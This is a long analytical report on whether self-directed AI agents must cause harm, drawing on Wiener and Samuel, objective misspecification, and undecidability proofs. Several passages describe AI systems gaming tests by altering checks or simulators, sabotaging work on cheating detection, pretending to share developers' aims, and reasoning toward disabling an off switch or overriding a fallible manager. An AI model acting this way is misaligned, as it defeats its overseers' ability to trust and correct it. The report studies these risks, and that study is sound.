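# Will AI systems that act for themselves inevitably cause harm because people are imperfect?

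## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim that self-directed AI will inevitably cause harm belongs to the field of AI safety. It starts from the common observation that people make mistakes, which get into the machines they build and the way they use them. The prediction is that a machine that chooses its own actions will eventually act on one of those mistakes and seriously harm someone. Critics accept the observation but dispute the prediction. They think the amount of harm depends mainly on where people use such machines and how they supervise them. The dispute gained practical importance at the end of 2024, when, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, "AI agents" began to be marketed as the next big advance in the technology.

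### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools such as code, email or a web browser. Suppose the office manager of a small firm notices that the internet provider charged the firm £84 twice in September. She types one sentence asking the agent to get the second payment back, without specifying or approving any of the steps. The agent finds the invoices in her mailbox and compares them with the bank statement. It then fills in the refund form on the provider's website. The form rejects the account number, so the agent looks through recent emails for the current one and tries again. Two days later it reads the provider's reply, checks that the money has arrived and tells her.

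A chatbot would have drafted a letter and left the rest to her. Older office software would have followed fixed if/then rules, which Microsoft's *What is an AI agent?* describes as useful but rigid, and would probably have stopped at the rejected form because nobody had written a rule for it. The agent gets past that point by working in a loop. It gathers information, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as the defining feature of an agent. The glossary uses "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

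Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an AI agent. Of the two companies they compare, OpenAI stresses that the system finishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process. Both descriptions fit the billing example.

The agent in that example has volition in the limited sense that it chooses intermediate aims and actions (find the invoices, get past the rejected form) without anyone approving each step. This definition concerns what the system does and implies nothing about consciousness. Volition in this sense comes in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase it: how much the operator leaves unspecified about how to reach the goal, how much the system affects the world without a person in between, how far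 it behaves as though it had an objective, and how far ahead it plans. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) adds persistence, the tendency to try another route when the first one fails.

Philosophers ask for more than this before they speak of agency, and they disagree about whether machines have it. Mitchell and her co-authors doubt that they do, since philosophers usually explain an action by the beliefs, desires and reasons behind it, and nobody has shown that AI agents have such states. Keshet (2026) goes further in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A language model, the kind of system at the core of most current agents, computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and draws one, and Keshet argues that such a draw is neither a choice nor a commitment. By contrast, List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would grant a machine free will if the best explanation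 of its behaviour treats it as pursuing goals, having more than one course of action open to it, and controlling which one it takes. He leaves open whether any present system qualifies. The argument about harm does not depend on settling this disagreement, because if the agent disputes the wrong payment, the firm's money moves in the same way whether or not the agent "chose" in Keshet's sense.

Volition in the functional sense is different from autonomy, which is how much a system may do without a person deciding or approving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. A highly capable agent that must ask permission before each action is the opposite case.

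### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People are fallible.
2. Their errors enter the design and the use of machines.
3. A machine that acts for itself turns errors into actions before anyone checks them.
4. Over enough use, some of those actions do serious harm.

Therefore AI agents will inevitably cause serious harm, meaning death, injury, large financial loss or lasting damage to systems that people depend on.

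Few researchers defend the claim in quite this form. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) come close in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, where they argue that systems learning from human data take on human failings, which have persisted in people "generation after generation". But they, like Mitchell and her co-authors, oppose full autonomy without human oversight. Both groups argue that the risk is too high, not that harm is inevitable.

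**People are fallible.** Hardly anyone disputes this. The psychologist James Reason, a central figure in the study of accidents, held that we should expect errors "even in the best organizations", a remark that *It is time to talk about people* applies to hospitals. *Errors and Action Monitoring*, on how the brain tracks its own slips, treats error as part of the brain's normal working. The premise requires only that the rate of error stays above zero however well people train. Safety researchers usually conclude from it that engineers should build systems that tolerate human error, and that conclusion is awkward for the argument.

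**Their errors enter machines** in two ways. A design flaw is an error in a system's objective, training, code or testing that exists before anyone uses it. The billing agent would have one if its developers had trained it to maximise refunds, whether or not the customer was owed them. This is a misspecified objective, a stated goal that omits or distorts something its developers care about. A use flaw is an error in how people configure, instruct or supervise a system, or in the permissions they give it. The office manager makes this kind of error if she lets the agent cancel payments when it only needs to read statements. Use flaws can also come from misunderstanding. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misjudged when they had to take over.

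For the premise to be true, some of these errors must survive testing and affect what the system does. Any sizable program easily meets both conditions. It is harder to say whether a machine can do harm without any human error, a question on which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disagreed in 1960. If it can, the premise understates the danger.

**The machine acts before anyone checks.** This is the first step in the argument that depends on autonomy. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts agents, which can cause harm directly, with chatbots, which often cause harm only when a person acts on their output. Suppose the second £84 was a legitimate charge for a line to the firm's new warehouse. If a chatbot had drafted a letter disputing the charge, the manager might have spotted the mistake before sending it. The agent instead disputes the payment with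 the bank, and the provider cuts off the line. An agent's steps also build on one another, so one misread invoice affects everything it does afterwards.

Yet an error is not a harm. As *Unreliable numbers*, on bad design in the handling of numbers, points out, one that somebody notices and repairs fast enough need not hurt anyone. So the premise is really about timing. Let *d* be the time it takes to detect the error, *r* the time to repair it, and *h* the time until the damage is past undoing. Harm gets through when

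*d* + *r* > *h*.

If a firm can withdraw a refund request within two weeks, *h* is long and the inequality will usually fail. For a bank transfer to a stranger or the deletion of records with no backup, *h* may be a few seconds. The premise is therefore true of some actions in some settings and false of others, and the people who set up an agent decide which actions it can take unchecked. I would not call the premise generally true of machines that act for themselves, and the argument works only if it is at least commonly true.

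**Over enough use, serious harm follows.** This premise depends on two conditions. First, use must continue without the chance of a serious failure shrinking towards zero, as it might if people learned from each failure and repaired its cause. Second, some of the errors that get through must be capable of doing serious damage. The size of the worst outcome depends on what the agent can do as well as on how many errors it makes. Wrong refund requests of £84 are a nuisance and an expense, but no number of them would injure anybody. An agent that can use only a calculator will not kill its user directly however long it runs, although somebody may rely on a wrong sum.

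### Which harm, and inevitable in what sense?

Much of the quarrel comes from people defending one conclusion with evidence for another. At least four are in circulation.

| Conclusion | What it asserts of AI agents | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Some harm | They will cost somebody something, if only an afternoon | A single case |
| Serious harm | They will cause death, injury, large financial loss or lasting damage | A case of that severity in which an agent's action was among the causes |
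| More harm than people | They will do more damage than people would at the same work | A comparison on the same tasks that counts severity as well as frequency |
| Catastrophe | They will do harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity | Reasoning about capability and control, since nobody can wait for a case |

In a hypothetical trial, a company gives 1,000 billing disputes to an agent and 1,000 similar ones to its clerks. The agent gets 20 wrong and the clerks 50, every mistake costs less than £100, and the company corrects them all. The trial shows that the agent causes some harm, but it is evidence against the claim that agents cause more harm than people, at least in billing. It provides no evidence about catastrophe. It also provides little evidence about serious harm, because a disaster that happens once in 10,000 disputes would be absent from a run of 1,000 about nine times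 out of ten.

A case of serious harm by an agent also does not show that agents are worse than the people they replace. If an agent deleted the only copy of a company's customer records, the harm would be serious, but employees have deleted databases too.

"Inevitable" is just as ambiguous. In its strictest sense it means logically necessary, so that accepting the premises and denying the harm would be a contradiction. A single flawed agent that corrects a bill and is then deleted, having done no harm, disproves the claim that every flawed agent must do harm. Only the fourth premise, which includes the condition "over enough use", can connect flaws to inevitable harm, and it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

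In a second sense, "inevitable" means certain given enough time. The probability of at least one serious accident climbs towards 1 as use accumulates, though any particular agent may run for years without one and nobody can predict when one will happen. Most people seem to mean this when they say something is bound to go wrong. Whether harm is inevitable in this sense depends on how the chance of failure changes over time.

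Third, harm may be unavoidable in practice under present incentives. Safe deployment is possible in this case, but companies and governments have reasons not to pursue it. This claim is about markets and politics, so a new law or a large enough court judgment could make it false. The fact that computers run on fixed rules does not imply that harm is inevitable in any of the three senses. List cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that, in one sense, determinism does not imply inevitability.

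Combining the four conclusions with the three senses gives twelve claims. "Some harm, given enough time" is close to a truism about any widely used tool, and "catastrophe, as a matter of logic" would be very hard to defend. The claim worth arguing about is that serious harm is inevitable in the second or third sense.

### The rival thesis

The rival thesis is that harm from AI agents depends mainly on where people deploy them and how they oversee them, and only a little on autonomy itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, states this view most fully. They put the primary responsibility for preventing accidents on the companies that develop and deploy AI, as with other technologies. They expect market pressure to prompt much of this prevention and regulation to fill the gaps. Feng and colleagues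 lend this view some support by treating autonomy as something developers choose separately from a system's capability.

The rival thesis is a causal claim that the harm an agent causes will change a great deal if its surroundings change, even if the agent stays the same. This goes further than saying that humans are responsible for the harm. Chan and colleagues insist on human responsibility, as does Keshet, and Chan and colleagues also think that people do not fully control such systems. Someone could accept both of those points and still expect disaster.

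On this view, oversight covers every way people observe, approve, correct or stop a system in use. Approving each action is one extreme form, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is mostly a poor one, because it either loses the benefit of automation or leads people to approve actions without properly checking them. They prefer tools from older branches of engineering. The office manager could let the agent choose its own steps but give it only the access the job requires, allow only actions she can reverse, and have it stop automatically if it tries to move more than £100.

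Those examples help separate two theses that can otherwise be confused. A rule that the agent must ask before contacting the bank both improves oversight and reduces autonomy, so if harm then falls, both sides can cite the result as support. Monitoring, limits on access and reversible actions provide a fairer test because they leave the agent free to choose its steps within narrower bounds.

The rival thesis also has conditions. People must be able to tell in advance which settings are dangerous, their oversight must work at the speed and volume at which agents operate, and they must have reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their optimism could prove wrong if competition made firms careless, if one deployer grew so large that its accident would affect everyone, or if an agent escaped control and copied itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their thesis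 is compatible with some harm, even occasional serious harm, as long as better deployment would have prevented most of it.

Both sides accept that people are fallible, but they disagree about what autonomy adds. Defenders of the argument say it removes the person who could have caught a mistake before it took effect, and lets one flaw repeat across thousands of tasks before anyone reads the log. Opponents answer that other safeguards can replace that person. But those safeguards also depend on fallible people, such as the manager who sets the £100 limit and may type an extra zero.

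## Can a machine do harm that nobody put into it?

Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines that learn could do great damage without breaking down or disobeying anyone. The article appeared in *Science* in May, and in September Arthur Samuel, who had written a program at IBM that learned to play checkers, replied there that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Their disagreement bears on the argument's second premise, that human errors enter machines. If a machine can cause harm that does not come from human error, then removing the errors will not make it safe.

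### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Wiener rejects the opinion, which he attributes to the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His main evidence is machines that learn to play checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up fixed weights for pieces gained, mobility and so on, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also reviews past games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a machine could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not their final weights, and often did not foresee the machine's tactics.

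Wiener allows that people may always be able to understand what such a machine is doing, but perhaps only long after it has finished. He compares them to a driver who sees the wall too late to stop the car. This is the condition *d* + *r* > *h* from the previous section, with detection as the slow part. A working off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

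The rest of his case concerns the machine's purpose. In one example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a military machine learns from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Its policy wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Neither machine malfunctions. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

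Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives an abridged version of Samuel's reply. He says that, apart from occasional malfunctions, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He argues that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

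Samuel held this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) later drafted comments on a paper that Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. In one draft, Samuel complained that people who followed the paper's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". In another, he called the paper level-headed, preferred it to Wiener's later writings, and agreed with its view that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

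In his later work, Wiener still traced the harm to people. Somebody chose the wrong purpose for the bottle factory, and somebody wrote the wrong rules for the war game. Samuel traced it to people too, and inferred that the machine added no danger of its own. Wiener thought that it did, because it could carry a human mistake to its conclusion before anyone understood what was happening.

### What people put into a system that learns

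"Put in" can mean that people caused a behaviour, intended it, or could have foreseen it. Someone who types 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator has fixed the answer without knowing what it is. Samuel's claim is strongest as a claim about causes. It is weaker about foresight, because a programmer can write rules for deriving intermediate aims (his "subsidiary intentions") without thinking of every aim the rules will produce. The office manager in the earlier example never mentioned old emails, but her agent searched them for an account number.

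Machine learning has made this gap much wider. In the checkers programs of 1960, people wrote the list of factors and the machine adjusted the weights. The engineers of a modern language model choose the network's general design, the training data and a measure of success. A training procedure then sets billions of numbers that nobody writes or reads individually. Samuel's statement that a machine must first receive instructions on how to proceed no longer describes how people build these systems, and they often use machine learning because they have no such instructions to give. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of rewarding a system for curing cancer when the designer doesn't know how to do it.

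A machine can do harm without a will, so Samuel may still be right that machines have none. It is more useful to ask what kind of human error, if any, the harm requires. In the simplest case, the designers state the wrong objective.

### Objectives that leave something out

Suppose a clinic has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between seeing new patients (*a* hours) and following up old ones (*b* hours). The real value of the day's work is √*a* + √*b*, so the first hour spent on either is worth more than the tenth. The clinic uses a machine to schedule this time. Because new patients are easier to count than good follow-up, the machine's objective is √*a* alone.

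| New patients, *a* | Follow-up, *b* | Machine's score, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The clinic starts with 2 hours for new patients, which is too few, so the machine's changes are improvements until it reaches 5 hours. Nothing in the objective makes it stop there. Every further hour it moves raises its score and lowers the true value, and the last hour does the most damage, adding 0.16 to the score and lowering the true value by 0.84. A manager who checked the results early would have seen the score and the clinic's work improving together, and might well have decided the objective was good.

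Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The machine maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If any of a missing attribute remained, the machine could still trade it for a higher score, which is why follow-up in the clinic ends at zero.

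The second theorem concerns how bad things get. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising an incomplete objective will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it, provided that two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.) Among the cases that satisfy this are those in which each attribute matters less and less as it grows, under some further assumptions about how utilities and costs add up.
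- At least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it fails, a machine could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever without guaranteeing the person's ruin.

The clinic shows why the second condition matters. Follow-up cannot fall below zero hours, so the true value never drops below 3.16 and the loss is limited. An incomplete objective therefore does not cause unlimited harm by itself, because the harm depends on how much there is to lose in whatever the objective leaves out. A real clinic with no follow-up might miss a cancer, and √*b* would greatly understate that harm because it gives zero follow-up a value of zero rather than a negative value.

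The theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two alternatives. In the first, the machine has to leave the missing attributes exactly as they are, so every gain in its score is a real gain. This is safe but can be useless. With all 10 hours already in use and follow-up fixed at 8, the clinic cannot give new patients more than 2. In the second, a person revises the objective at intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the clinic, the person would name new patients until they had 5 hours and then stop, because at that point an extra hour is worth the same to new patients as to follow-up. This method is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to make the next revision. A deployment may or may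 not meet these conditions, and Wiener worried about the one on speed.

Marklund and his co-authors extend the argument from loss to catastrophe. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed objective, which scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted and would do little damage. Engineers could close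 this loophole once they knew about it, and Marklund and colleagues write that "No single bad outcome is inevitable", but they worry that there are too many possible loopholes to list beforehand.

They express this as a minimum amount of information. For the agent to be safe, its objective must contain at least

(1 / *p*) × *D*

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over environments. *D* measures the gap between the lowest acceptable result and what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. The factor 1/*p* appears because describing one safe outcome is not enough. That outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of fallbacks.

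Made-up numbers show how much depends on *p*. If the lowest acceptable result is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, *D* is roughly 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. If *p* is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and his co-authors believe the realistic requirement is far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list of fallbacks might include millions or billions of outcomes.

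The proof depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. People generalise, so someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad also knows that one in Bradford would be bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups with the same value, but they still treat the groups as independent of one another and leave richer kinds of generalisation to later work. They also point out that companies usually stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change, which may not be maximising any objective while people use it. The theorem is a good reason not to build an extremely capable agent around one fixed score, but it does not predict how an office agent will behave.

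They propose the obvious remedies of limiting the agent's capability or continually updating its objective. They prove that, under mild conditions, a suitably restrained agent with an imperfect objective can produce better results than having no agent.

### Reward hacking in current systems

The grid example is a hypothetical case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing the task people meant. Most of the examples in the older literature are harmless, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and designers could usually fix the objective. Agents that write code have made the problem more pressing, because developers judge code largely by whether it passes tests, and an agent with access to the tests can sometimes change them. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this tendency by giving agents programming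 tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent that passes must have cheated.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the setting. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 hacked its score in about 30% of attempts on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger and more varied set. METR said the likely reason was that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. This supports the rival thesis, since the same model behaved very differently when its surroundings changed. But a company that hides the scoring code to prevent this has to keep it hidden from an agent whose job is to explore code.

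In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also misbehaves in other ways. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

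The remedy that worked best was to describe cheating in the training prompts as acceptable in that setting. The model went on cheating but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. One plausible reading is that cheating against instructions teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not.

The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary development. It does bear on Samuel's claim. He could trace every cause of the sabotage to the documents and the faulty tasks, which people had put in. But nobody had asked for sabotage or rewarded it, and someone who inspected the faulty tasks would have expected the model to cheat on tests but do nothing worse.

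### Goal misgeneralisation

In all of these cases the score itself was faulty, but machines can also learn the wrong aim from a correct score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive accurate feedback throughout training, then competently pursue a different aim in a new situation. This happens because two different aims can earn the same reward in training, and the training then does not determine which one the system learns. The paper says only that a system behaves as though it had a goal. It does not attribute desires to the system, so Samuel's point about the will does not apply.

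The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Only the coin had ever been rewarded, but in training, going right had earned the same points as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

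Testers could easily miss this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. Testers could mistake that for partial success if they didn't know that the baseline agent managed 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from the agent getting better at avoiding monsters and lava. If so, it had learned almost nothing about coins and mostly ran into them by accident.

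A system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that simply fails. In another experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and lost points again and again, even though it could observe the losses. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its way and got stuck, which did no harm.

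A small change to the training often fixes the problem, if somebody knows what to change. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the agent collects apples while monsters attack. An agent trained only on 25-step games kept gathering shields in longer games after all the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games did not, because its training had included periods without monsters.

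The researchers put the coin in the same place on purpose, but a team that did it by accident would have made a human error of the kind this report calls a design flaw, because their training data was too narrow. That label fits less well when nobody could have known which difference would matter. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of trials. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. Every training set leaves countless such ambiguities, and designers cannot resolve them all in advance. The second premise should therefore cover gaps in foresight as well as mistakes. That makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means that careful work alone cannot guarantee that a system has learned the right goal.

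Such gaps do not necessarily cause serious harm. These are small games, and in most of them the designers could fix the problem and train again. One of the games shows when that approach fails. An agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it is bad at chopping, so getting faster is always an improvement. Once it is good, it usually cuts down nearly everything and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees alone. Shah and colleagues found that in a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover. The fourth premise allowed that people might learn from each failure and repair its cause, but they can do so only if the failure is one they can recover from.

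### Resources and the off switch

Another argument is that a machine with almost any aim has reason to acquire resources and avoid being stopped. Suppose an agent aims to obtain as many refunds as possible this month. It expects to obtain 10 if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that the manager will switch it off on the first day, so its expected total is 8. If it could disable the switch but would obtain one fewer refund because of the time this took, its expected total would be 9. It therefore has reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. It has the same reason to get access to a second mailbox or more computing power. Researchers call such aims instrumental because the agent wants them for the sake of something else.

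Langosco and colleagues think that this could make goal misgeneralisation dangerous in very advanced systems, which might deceive their operators or stop them from shutting the system down. Their own experiments include a milder, related problem. An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. The agent had come to treat keys as a goal in themselves, but this was a habit left over from training, whereas the argument about off switches concerns a system that works out for itself what would help it.

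The argument concerns most goals a machine could have, but developers do not pick goals at random, and training may favour goals for which the conclusion fails. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead, knows about the switch and can reach it. In many narrow tasks, the agent has almost no incentive to disable the switch. If it has to recover one payment of £84 and has a 1% chance of being stopped before it finishes, it would gain at most 84p on average by disabling the switch.

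Harm is also easier to foresee when a task is narrow. Wiener did not worry about noughts and crosses because players can consider every possibility, unlike in chess, war and business, for which nobody has a complete theory. A company can therefore avoid much of the danger by giving agents only small, well-understood jobs, but customers mostly want agents for jobs that are larger or less well understood.

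Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a remedy for more ambitious systems, which is to build a machine that is uncertain what its objective is and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. He and three colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out one consequence in a model called the off-switch game. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it. Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the machine doesn't know. If she knows *U* and decides correctly, letting her decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the machine can get by deciding alone.

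Suppose the billing agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the second payment was a mistake. Disputing it gains the firm 10 if it was a mistake and loses the firm 20 if it was legitimate. If the agent disputes it without asking, the firm gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the manager knows the truth and blocks the dispute when the payment was legitimate, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore serves its own goal better by leaving her in charge. An agent that was certain the payment was a mistake would expect 10 either way, so it would gain nothing from her judgement.

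The reassuring result depends on the manager being right, an assumption that conflicts with the argument about imperfect people. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in each case. Letting her decide is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Above that error rate, the agent expects to do better by ignoring her. So the agent can have reason to defer to a manager who makes many mistakes, but only while it is unsure enough of its own judgement. A confident agent has a reason to go around even a slightly unreliable manager, and a badly designed agent could be confident and mistaken.

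It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a machine is really uncertain. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they gave it the sum 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, it replied "What's 6?" It had learned to start with a question even when there was nothing to clear up. An agent could likewise learn to ask for approval without being uncertain about what to do.

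### Is obedience the greater danger?

Stories about machines that refuse to be switched off can distract from the harm done by machines that do as they are told. The fairy tales Wiener retells are all about obedience. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The bottle factory followed its owner's instructions until he was bankrupt. Samuel's position also leads to this concern. If a machine has only the intentions that people give it, the danger lies in what people intend and how well they express it.

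Modern systems provide some support for this view. Shah and colleagues include InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, among their cases of goal misgeneralisation. They interpret it as having learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. An off switch does not help if the person holding it wants the harmful answer or does not recognise the harm. Anthropic's sabotage result is evidence of the opposite danger, since the model worked against the people who had given it the task. There is no common measure for comparing the two dangers, but obedience requires much less ability from the machine, and people have always given bad instructions.

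Wiener saw a conflict between the two ways of being safe. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. An agent able to recognise a bad instruction needs some freedom to decline it. In most cases, it can have that freedom without also being free to resist correction. The billing agent could refuse to dispute a charge it believes is legitimate and still let the manager switch it off. This works as long as stopping is harmless. If the agent were running a ventilator and the manager switched the agent off by mistake, the patient would be better off if the agent resisted.

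## Is there a proof that autonomous AI cannot be made safe?

If harm from AI agents were inevitable in the strictest sense, someone could in principle prove it, as mathematicians have proved that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Several researchers claim to have proved something weaker, that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety. The best-known of these proofs comes from the theory of computation, and others draw on information theory and the philosophy of science.

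### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds up a column of figures stops at the bottom of the column, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. For other programs it is hard to tell. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians since Christian Goldbach in 1742 have suspected that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether this short program would ever stop.

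The halting problem is to find a program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program, here called Halt, can exist. If Halt existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, that runs Halt on Contrary's own code and then does the opposite of what Halt reports. Contrary would run forever if Halt reported that it would stop, and would stop if Halt reported that it would run forever. Halt would be wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

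*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalogue that lists whether each book's author will write a sequel. The catalogue fails once an author looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Many cases may still be easy to answer, such as a program that adds up a column of numbers.

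### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's result to AI. They imagine a checker, Harm, that takes any program and input and reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. A control program could then block the harmful runs and allow the rest. They prove that Harm cannot exist by showing that it would solve the halting problem:

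1. Take any program *T* with any input, and run it in isolation, so that the computation itself cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something that harms people.
3. If *T* stops, the new program does harm. If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. Run Harm on the new program. "Harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.

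Harm could therefore be used to build Halt, which Turing showed is impossible. If *T* is the search through the even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a correct verdict on harm would also settle the conjecture.

The same argument works for properties other than harm. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no program can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 1,000 lines.

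Alfonseca and his co-authors connect this with AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine, one that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, could run any program. Checking that machine would then mean checking every program.

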